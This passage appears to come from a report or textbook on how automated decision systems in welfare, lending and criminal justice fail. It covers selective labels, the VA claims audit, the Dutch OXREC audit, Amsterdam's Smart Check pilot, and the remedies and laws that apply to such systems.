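A harder test uses cases from a later year or another place. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests of a widely used American hospital model for sepsis. The model missed 67 per cent of patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A court that buys a risk tool has the same reason to test it locally before trusting the vendor's figures.

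Calibration checks and error rates by group also depend on the recorded outcome. The health-care software that predicted costs looked well calibrated for Black and white patients until researchers compared its scores with how sick the patients were.

### What counts as an error in a case file

An auditor can check a sample of decisions against the documents and the rules. The error rate depends on what the auditor counts as an error.

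The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses rule-based software to grant monthly payments to the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, covers about 8,100 automated grants made in the year to August 2024. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural deficiency, such as a letter that left out some of the evidence. But the evidence supported most of the grants. The auditors estimated that at least 2 per cent, or about 160, led to improper payments. These came to at least $2.7 million.

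WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) uses the first figure in its headline, which makes the harm sound much worse than it was. The article also describes a more serious mistake. The software granted a claim because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, as the cause of death.

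The audit could not find families whom the VA had wrongly refused, because the software sends staff any claim it can't grant. The VA's own quality checklist for automated claims mostly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its programmed rules, so a decision based on a bad rule could pass. By July 2026 the VA had acted on a recommendation to revise the checklist, according to VA OIG.

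Samples can also miss rare mistakes. If one decision in 1,000 is disastrously wrong, a random sample of 300 files has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.999³⁰⁰).

### Appeals, complaints and incident reports

The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable measure of the error rate, though courts and agencies often publish it. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

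| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 200 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 180 | 120 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 25% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 40% |

Agency B seems more accurate but makes four times as many mistakes. Perhaps its letters are so vague that people with good cases don't realise they could win. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, and *w* and *r* are the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, then

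share of appeals that succeed = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

This equals *e* only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. In its fuller review of MiDAS, Michigan reversed about 70 per cent of fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Appeals are more useful for finding causes. If a tribunal gives the same reason for reversing many decisions, as the Australian tribunal did when it rejected income averaging, the agency probably has a faulty rule.

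Complaints can reveal a problem sooner, but someone who received too much money is unlikely to complain. An investigator can look for similar failures in the AI Incident Database, where annotators are asked to support their labels with passages from news reports. The database doesn't count the decisions that went well, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Why lenders can't see their wrongful refusals

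Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. It never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid, so it cannot tell how many of its refusals were mistakes. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 3.5 per cent, if all 300 would have repaid, to 33.5 per cent, if none would have.

This is the selective labels problem. The lender might try to get around it by assuming that refused applicants would behave like approved applicants with the same recorded details. Here is how that could go wrong for 100 first-time borrowers:

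1. Loan officers ask for rent receipts. They approve the 40 people who bring them and refuse the other 60, but nobody enters the receipts in the database.
2. Two of the 40 default, so the records show a 5 per cent default rate for first-time borrowers.
3. The lender trains a model on those records, and the model gives every first-time borrower a 5 per cent risk.
4. The lender replaces its officers with the model and approves all of the next 100. Two of the 40 with receipts default, as before, but so do 15 of the 60 without them. The real default rate is 17 per cent.

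A held-out test would not have warned the lender, because the held-out cases would also have come from people whom the officers had approved.

The opposite mistake can last longer. If the officers had refused every first-time borrower, they would never have seen repayments that proved them wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem for models that developers repeatedly retrain. Each model's decisions determine which outcomes are available to train the next one. In one example, a model accepts only one type of person and all of them succeed, so the new data contain no sign that anything is wrong.

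Selective labels also distort measures of fairness. Coston and colleagues cite a study of consumer lending in which differences between groups were smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

### Partial solutions to selective labels

Statisticians can give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. This assumes that the lender recorded everything that affected both approval and repayment. The missing rent receipts would violate that assumption. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without hidden facts. If a lender never approves a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar borrowers to give extra weight to.

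Another method compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 30 default. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 64 default. Since the two groups are alike, the lenient officer's extra 200 approvals account for the extra 34 defaults. About 17 per cent of these borderline applicants default, so the strict officer is turning away many people who would repay.

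This calculation requires applications to reach the officers roughly at random. It also assumes that the officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing, and that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If one officer trusts self-employed people and the other trusts young people, the extra 200 are not a single borderline group. The method also provides no information about the people both officers would refuse.

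The same data can test a model. The lender uses the model to remove the riskiest 200 of the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, then counts the defaults among the remaining 600. If there are only 24, the model has done better than the strict officer with the same number of approvals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier research that used this technique, called contraction, to show that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. A lender that has replaced all its officers with one program and one threshold can't use contraction, because it no longer has lenient and strict decisions to compare.

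A lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approves 100 of them and 20 default, it can estimate that 20 per cent of all such applicants would default, give or take about 8 percentage points. If each default costs £4,000 and each repaid loan earns £360, the experiment costs the lender about £51,000. It also leaves 20 people with a debt they couldn't repay.

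Random samples are easier to justify when the decision does little harm. The American tax authority has audited randomly chosen taxpayers, which helps it learn about people its usual methods would not select, though these audits take up honest people's time. A court would struggle to justify releasing a random sample of defendants it considered dangerous.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a cheaper approach that relies on agreement between experts. If experienced loan officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, developers can treat those applicants as likely to default. But officers who share a prejudice also agree with one another, and developers may not be able to tell from the data whether agreement reflects prejudice or expertise.

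### Questions to ask before building a model

Coston and colleagues argue that developers should establish a model's validity, meaning that it predicts what they think it predicts, before they test its fairness. If the target is wrong, equal error rates tell a court or agency little about whether it treats people fairly. They sketch a series of questions for the people considering a model:

1. What is the decision, and what would make it a good one?
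2. What would they ask an oracle who knew the future, and how does the outcome in their data differ from the oracle's answer?
3. Is there a defensible reason to think that each input affects the outcome?
4. How do the people, places and years in the data differ from those the model will be used on?
5. What benefits do they expect, and are these worth the remaining mismatches?

Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to use predictions to decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Its staff would want to know whether a child will suffer harm in the next year, but their records might show only whether someone reports the family again. People can report a family whose child is safe, and harm to a child can go unreported.

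The agency's past decisions can also skew a model's predictions. Some families did well because an investigation led to help. A model that doesn't account for this may rate similar families as low risk, and the agency would then stop investigating the kind of families it had been helping.

Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to checklists, because a list of tasks to finish before launch implies that the launch will go ahead. But their questions are only an outline, and an agency that wants a model could still write reassuring answers.

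### Measuring effects on decisions and outcomes

A valid prediction may not improve decisions or outcomes. Liu and colleagues divide the process into four stages: facts about a person, the score they produce, the decision it influences, and the resulting outcome for the person. Tests on past data mostly compare the score with the outcome, so they can't show whether an official would have decided differently without the score, or whether the decision helped. Liu and colleagues therefore want organisations to evaluate a system as they would any other change in policy, by its effects on decisions and outcomes.

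Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure failures and trace them to a cause. In a trial in Dane County, a risk score modestly changed bail decisions but had no detectable effect on new crime. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare people just above and below a cut-off, as they did in Virginia. The result applies only to people near the cut-off. Trials have limits too, because officials who know researchers are watching may pay more attention to the software than usual.

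The choice of outcomes matters as much as the method. If a court counted only missed court dates and crimes in the community, it could achieve a perfect result by detaining everyone, because a defendant in jail can do neither. The court therefore has to count detention as a harm too.

A fair evaluation also compares the software with a realistic alternative, such as caseworkers or a written rule, on the same cases and with the same definition of error. Suppose caseworkers decide 1,000 claims and get 900 right, including 580 of the 600 easiest. The agency then gives the 600 easiest claims to software, which gets 570 right (95 per cent). Staff decide the 400 harder claims and get 320 right (80 per cent). The software looks more accurate than the staff, but the total number of correct decisions has fallen to 890 because the software gets 10 fewer of the easy claims right than the staff did.

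The VA's audits could easily produce a misleading comparison of this kind. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made at least one error in about 34 per cent of 27,100 cases involving cuts to disability payments. The staff were doing a different job from the software, so this figure can't fairly be compared with the software's 98 per cent, which would make people look better, or its 2 per cent, which would make them look worse.

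A system may improve on the alternative but still achieve too little to justify its use, and tests of its accuracy or fairness can't settle whether the gains are enough. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told PublicTechnology that the limited gains from DWP's advances model raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

### An order of investigation

When a decision seems wrong, it makes sense to start with the checks that depend least on anyone's opinion:

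1. Reproduce the decision. Run the version of the software that was in use at the time on the same inputs. If repeated runs give different answers, the system has impaired reliability.
2. Check the records and rules. Compare the inputs with the original documents and the code with the law or policy. A mismatch points to error.
3. Repeat the decision under small changes. Reword a statement, or try an equally accurate model. If a change that shouldn't matter alters the result, the problem is again one of reliability.
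4. Test the target. Compare the scores with another measure of what the organisation wants, such as illness instead of cost. If the model predicts its target well but does badly on the other measure, suspect a value failure.
5. Recompute the threshold under stated costs. Ask how bad each kind of mistake is, and work out the threshold that follows. If the real one is very different, either someone weighed the harms badly or someone gains from the difference.
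6. Examine contracts, performance targets and warnings. These can show who benefited, what they knew and when they knew it, which is the main evidence of an incentive failure.

If the first three steps find no fault but the prediction was still wrong, the likely explanation is ignorance. To confirm this, the investigator has to obtain a new fact, such as Nadia's rent history, and check whether it would have changed the decision. If no available fact would have changed it, the outcome may have been impossible to predict.

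The second step can find faults that a test would miss if it treated past decisions as correct. Willamette Week's *Audit* (2026) reports that Oregon's eligibility software for a time lacked the lower income limit for one health programme, so it admitted about 3,600 people who earned too little, though most would probably have qualified for the state's standard programme. State officials say they found and fixed the error before the audit.

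The later steps are still worth doing after an error is found. Robodebt's income averaging would have failed the second step, but only the documents showed why it continued for years.

A system with a value or incentive failure can pass every accuracy test because the tests check its predictions against its target. The model that predicted Nadia's late instalment and the model that rated her a safe borrower would both pass, although she lost the loan each time.

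Incentives can also distort how errors are measured. Liu and colleagues cite research on the American board that hears veterans' appeals, which lowered its standard of review to keep reporting high accuracy. An investigator should therefore ask who chose the definition of an error and whether it has changed.

### The audit of a Dutch reoffending score

Dutch probation officers use a risk score called OXREC in every case when they advise courts on defendants. The tool, developed at Oxford University, uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years and rates the risk as low, medium or high. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined how the probation services used it.

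The inspectors read the program code, its version history and the design documents. They found that programmers had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it. The weight for drug problems was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both mistakes dated from 2018, when the services started using the tool.

A Dutch validation study had not prevented this, presumably because it tested the published formula and not the services' own software. The study found that the tool predicted less well in the Netherlands (AUC 0.68) than in Sweden (0.75), where its developers had built it. The Dutch scores were also too high, so the developers lowered them all in the same way.

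The inspectors then ran the possible combinations of answers through two versions of the tool, one as the services used it and one as its developers intended. The table shows how often, in per cent, the services' version gave the right risk category.

| Category given by the services' version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8 | 94.2 |
| Too low | 14.4 | 4.2 |
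| Too high | 6.7 | 1.7 |

A category is "correct" here if it is the one OXREC should have given, whatever the person went on to do. Some combinations of answers are more common than others, so the share of real defendants with a wrong category could be higher or lower than the figures in the table. The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) puts the share at about a quarter, higher than either figure.

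Other faults were in the data. The developers had used records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch services also scored suspects and people who had never been to prison. Eleven of the 13 facts had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. The services also scored everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, and officers had no way to enter one. Asking Coston and colleagues' questions about the people and measurements in the data would have revealed most of these problems before the launch.

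The inspectors also questioned whether the tool should use a person's income and neighbourhood, which could disadvantage people with a migration background even if both improve its predictions. Professor Gijs van Dijck had warned about possible ethnic profiling in 2020. The services decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. Nobody had clear responsibility for checking and maintaining the tool, so neglect seems to explain better than profit why the faults lasted seven years.

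The services have since paused OXREC while they correct it. The Inspectorate did not study how much the scores had changed officers' advice or the courts' sentences. To find out, someone would have to rescore the actual defendants with the correct formula, then check what officers recommended and judges decided in the cases where the category changed.

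## Remedies and which failures they address

OXREC's faults have different causes and need different remedies. The Dutch probation services can fix its swapped formulas by editing a few lines of code, but that won't make Swedish prison records a better guide to Dutch suspects or settle whether a defendant's neighbourhood should count against him.

| Kind of failure | Main remedies | Why they may fall short |
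|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Collect the missing fact, pass the case to a person, or stop predicting | Some facts lie in the future |
| Error | Check before acting, test the code against the law, keep paying during an appeal | Nobody thinks to test every case |
| Impaired reliability | Monitor results, refit the model, set an expiry date | Outcomes can take years to appear |
| Value failure | Change the target or threshold, look for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities | People disagree about the right aim |
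| Incentive failure | Change what earns money, publish results, protect people who give warnings, charge operators for wrongful decisions | Most wrongful decisions stay hidden |

### Missing facts and the option not to predict

The cheapest remedy for ignorance is often to ask. Nadia's lender could have approved her if it had requested proof of her rent payments.

A system can also abstain, passing cases it is unsure about to a person. Suppose a benefit agency's software correctly decides 97 per cent of 700 clear claims and 65 per cent of 300 unclear ones. If it decides all of them, it makes 126 mistakes. If staff decide the unclear claims instead and get 85 per cent right, the total falls to 66, but if they get only 60 per cent right, it rises to 141.

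Abstention has other limits. It doesn't help when software assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, and people with sparse records may wait longest for an answer. A court would also have to stop judges from reading a missing score as a bad one, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with an unticked box.

Sometimes it is better not to build the predictor. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reviews 774 uses of AI and argues that developers should first compare the performance they can realistically expect with the performance the task requires. A rough transcript is useful for a voicemail, for example, but not for a trial. The paper also reports that criticism of tools for predicting child maltreatment led developers towards preventive systems, where mistakes do less harm.

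### Checking before the money stops

An agency can prevent many errors by confirming a suspicious match with a second source before acting on it, as HMRC now does with payroll records.

Lawyers can find mistakes in code by writing imaginary cases, working out the right answers by hand and running the cases after every software update. One case like Leah's, in which a job ended before the claim began, would have exposed Robodebt's averaging. Such tests would have missed New Zealand's winter payment mistake if the lawyers had taken their answers from the Act, because the mistake was in the Act.

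Some errors will get through, so it matters whether the agency keeps paying people while it investigates them. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive £400 a month, and its checks take two months. If 600 are entitled to the money, stopping payments immediately withholds £480,000 from them. Continuing to pay everyone sends £320,000 to the 400 who are not entitled to it, though the agency can recover some of that money later.

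### Monitoring and expiry dates

A court can check a risk tool by comparing the number of rearrests with the number it predicted. If 400 defendants each have a 30 per cent risk, the court should expect about 120 rearrests. Chance alone typically moves that figure by about 9, from

√(400 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 9.2.

If police rearrest only 90 people, the shortfall is more than three times that size. The court should then stop relying on the scores until someone refits the model on recent cases.

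Monitoring is easy to neglect, as OXREC's seven years of wrong formulas show. With an expiry date, neglect would end the tool's use, because a court would have to stop using it on a fixed day unless someone showed, with recent local data, that it still worked.

Language models need more frequent checks because a supplier can change the model at any time. An agency could keep a fixed set of cases and run each one several times after every update. For a task like adding up Nadia's wages, ordinary code would be simpler.

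### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Changing the target a model predicts can remove much of a disparity, as happened when the developers of the health-care algorithm had it predict a combination of health and cost. If the target is sound, a lender can train many equally accurate models, which often disagree about individuals, and choose one that disadvantages a group less.

Suppose a lender trains 50 models, and each correctly predicts the outcome of 90 per cent of past loans. The model it planned to use approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants. Another approves 69 per cent of white applicants and 62 per cent of Black applicants. The lender loses no accuracy by choosing the second model.

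Some of the second model's advantage may be luck, since the lender picked the best of 50 on one set of records, so the lender needs to repeat the comparison on new applicants. The choice is harder if the fairer model is slightly less accurate. A law firm that monitored Upstart's lending finished its work in 2024 without agreeing with the company on how much accuracy a fairer model could reasonably lose.

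### Making wrongful decisions expensive

The imaginary agency that stopped 10,000 awards had a £3 million surplus because wrongly refused claimants bore £6 million of the cost. If the law required the agency to repay people who had given up and compensate everyone for missed rent and lost time, it would instead lose £3 million.

A penalty for a wrongful decision has to reflect the chance of detection. In the earlier Medicare example, a WISeR company earned $3,870 for refusing a nerve stimulator, and a wrongful refusal cost it an extra $200 to handle. If somebody overturns the refusal with probability *a* and the company then pays a penalty *P*, its expected gain is

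(1 − *a*) × $3,870 − $200 − *aP*.

When *a* is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be at least $14,480 to remove the gain. But a company facing large penalties might approve wasteful treatment to be safe. Medicare could instead pay the same fee for approvals and refusals, then check a random sample of both.

Staff often see problems before managers do, as they did with New Zealand's winter payments. An agency could let staff report these directly to an outside auditor and protect them from punishment for doing so. It could also publish its error rates and the payment terms in its contracts, so outsiders could see who gains from a refusal.

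### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications for likely mistakes or fraud. The city started designing it in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes its history. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those they investigated, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

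The model used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each fact raised or lowered a score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided substitutes for them, such as postcodes. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register.

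Developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by journalists who obtained the code, reports that the city admitted its labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged some groups more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias.

The city consulted the accountancy firm Deloitte and its own data protection officer, who approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected to it. In response, the city used fewer facts about applicants and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the model. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

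### Four measures of fairness and one correction

The table shows how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

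The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted groups to share the burden of wrongful investigations equally.

That measure can hide unequal error rates among innocent people, because it divides by everyone in the group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the model wrongly flags 100 in each. The measure is the same for both groups. But if 800 people in the first group and 500 in the second have done nothing wrong, an innocent person has a 12.5 per cent chance of being flagged in the first group and 20 per cent in the second.

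The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam then reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In a common version of the method, each case gets the weight

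(size of group × number with that outcome) / (total cases × number in the group with that outcome).

Suppose the records cover 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 deserved investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 did. Each Western applicant who deserved investigation gets a weight of (500 × 500) / (1,000 × 200) = 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 0.83. The weights are reversed for applicants who did not deserve it. After weighting, half of each group appears to have deserved investigation, so the model is less likely to associate non-Western applicants with suspicion.

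In the city's tests, this nearly eliminated the gap it had targeted. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that the method most harms small groups in which the outcome is more common. Overall accuracy and equality measures don't reveal this harm, so the paper recommends checking each group's error rates before and after the correction.

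### Why the pilot failed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding incorrect applications. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

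Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A correction for the different base rate shows how much this could matter:

real odds = score odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases but only 7 per cent of real ones deserved investigation, the real odds at that score are

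(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real probability above 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This assumes the model was calibrated on its training data and that the two populations differed only in their base rates.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because the pilot was small. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22 per cent more often, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. According to the Pulitzer Center, caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them, which prevented a direct comparison.

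In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Success, failure or a test that ended too soon

One reading is that the safeguards worked, because the city measured the harm in a limited pilot and stopped before the model could affect many more people. That outcome is much better than Michigan's or Australia's.

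Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. At least the threshold looked fixable. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose own biases the city had measured but not corrected.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was a bad idea from the start. Even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it could be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular areas. He also questioned whether the city should judge people by predictions at all, and asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

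The pilot doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible, because the city changed only one technical feature to reduce bias and tested it once. But de Koning's case for another year is weak, because the model offered no improvement over caseworkers and the people it would scrutinise had clearly rejected it. Smart Check's best contribution may have been measuring caseworkers' bias, which the city could have acted on without a model.

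### Notice and reasons

Telling people why they were refused credit helps them find and correct mistakes. American lenders generally have 30 days to tell applicants they have been refused, and must give the main reasons or explain how to request them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute its contents. This can help applicants whose files contain errors, but not those refused on the basis of correct files.

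European law covers some scores as well as decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by buying the score from another company.

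In February 2025, the court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

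Eric Loomis had less access to the method behind his COMPAS score, although he faced prison. Rost (2026) explains in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that Wisconsin's court accepted this but barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Rost argues that COMPAS is simple enough for an expert to assess, so forced disclosure would address much of the problem. Disclosure would make errors easier to find, but a defendant who knows how the tool predicts arrest may still object to being sentenced on that prediction.

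### Hearings, review and compensation

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. Recipients were entitled to advance notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. The court reasoned that someone who loses the money they live on may be unable to wait for a later hearing.

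Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court ruled that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Under this test, a high error rate in an automated system should strengthen the case for an earlier hearing. In Michigan, even a brief hearing could have prevented many false accusations.

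Courts can also reject a whole system. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, violated human rights (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025). The court objected that outsiders could not adequately check how SyRI worked. A claimant appealing only her own refusal would have had little chance of getting such a ruling.

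Compensation addresses the harm that remains after an agency corrects a decision. It also gives the agency a reason to prevent further mistakes, but only if the sums are large enough. HMRC's small payments to parents probably gave it little reason to change. Robodebt's settlements cost far more, but most of the money came years after the scheme ended.

### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring, decisions about eligibility for public benefits and some tools for judges as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The data protection rights in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases already apply.

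American credit law now protects people less against unintended discrimination. *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary by the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), describes an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test". This test let people challenge a lender's practice because of its unequal results, without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the consumer group NCLC.

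Under the new wording, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with that intention. A lender that never tests its model may therefore face less legal risk under this law than before. States can still enforce their own discrimination laws, and the rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised claims based on unequal effects in 2015.

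Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's revised ECOA rule. The plaintiffs in the first include SolasAI, which sells software for reducing bias in credit models and so has a commercial interest in the result (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and written arguments will continue until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). Rouzer announced the second case, filed in Massachusetts in October, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

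Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops annual impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead disclose their use of automated systems, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and let people correct personal data. They must also offer review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, as far as is "commercially reasonable".

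The Colorado law covers lending and essential government services but not sentencing. Its right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so Nadia could correct the stranger's debt, but Tom would have to rely on human review. A company that declines a review because of the cost must support that decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law also addresses incentives by voiding contracts that make someone else liable for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems.

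Colorado adopted the detailed rules in November, but enforcement may be delayed because the AI company xAI has challenged the law. The state can't enforce it until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's expected request to block it (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), but they apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law.

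Australia's planned framework for automation in government services grew out of Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended consistent legal rules, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and publication of the rules behind the software. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government consulted on the framework in late 2024. Separately, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies certain automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

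### Whether notices, audits and appeals reduce harm

Correcting errors in records is the remedy with the best evidence. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About a fifth disputed something and got a correction, and about 5 per cent of all participants moved into a better risk category as a result. Most people who are refused credit don't have expert help, so refusal notices alone probably achieve less.

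Public notices can also mislead. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still credits the model with more equal treatment and better judgement than staff. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

Audits seem to work better when they name the companies responsible. After researchers published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis software, a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini in 2019 found that all three had greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Two companies the first audit had left out still had high error rates. A company can often improve face analysis by collecting better images, but an audit can't fix a court's inability to predict what a defendant will do.

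A legal duty to audit may achieve little if companies can decide it doesn't apply to them. New York City has required bias audits for some hiring software since 2023. Lucas Wright and co-authors examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gives employers so much discretion that the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it.

Appeals can help those who use them, but few people do. KFF found that in 2023, when private Medicare insurers refused advance approval for care, patients and doctors appealed in about 12 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. These figures don't show how many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong. In welfare, HMRC's new process suggests that early notice helps more than a later appeal, because parents can now reply before they lose any money.

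None of this shows that notices or appeals reduce value failures. A letter that accurately explains a bad target may help someone campaign against it, but the next applicant will still get the same decision.

### Why good advice can fail

Algorithmic recourse tells refused applicants what they could change to reverse the decision. Researchers usually look for the easiest such change. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) point out in *Your Recourse, My Loss?* that this approach treats each applicant as if nobody else were receiving advice.

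Suppose a lender has money for 100 more loans and tells each of 300 refused applicants to save another £500. If they all do, 200 of them will still have no loan, even though the advice was correct for any one of them acting alone. The lender may also raise its threshold, so that £500 is no longer enough.

The problem can occur even when there are enough loans for everyone. Two lenders, A and B, each have one loan left. The table shows how much more each applicant would need to save to get each loan.

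| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | £200 | £900 |
| Tom | £300 | £400 |

Advising both Nadia and Tom to apply to A would be cheapest, at £500 in total, but A can accept only one of them. The best workable plan is for Nadia to apply to A and Tom to B, which costs £600. If Tom reaches A first and Nadia has to use B, the total is £1,200.

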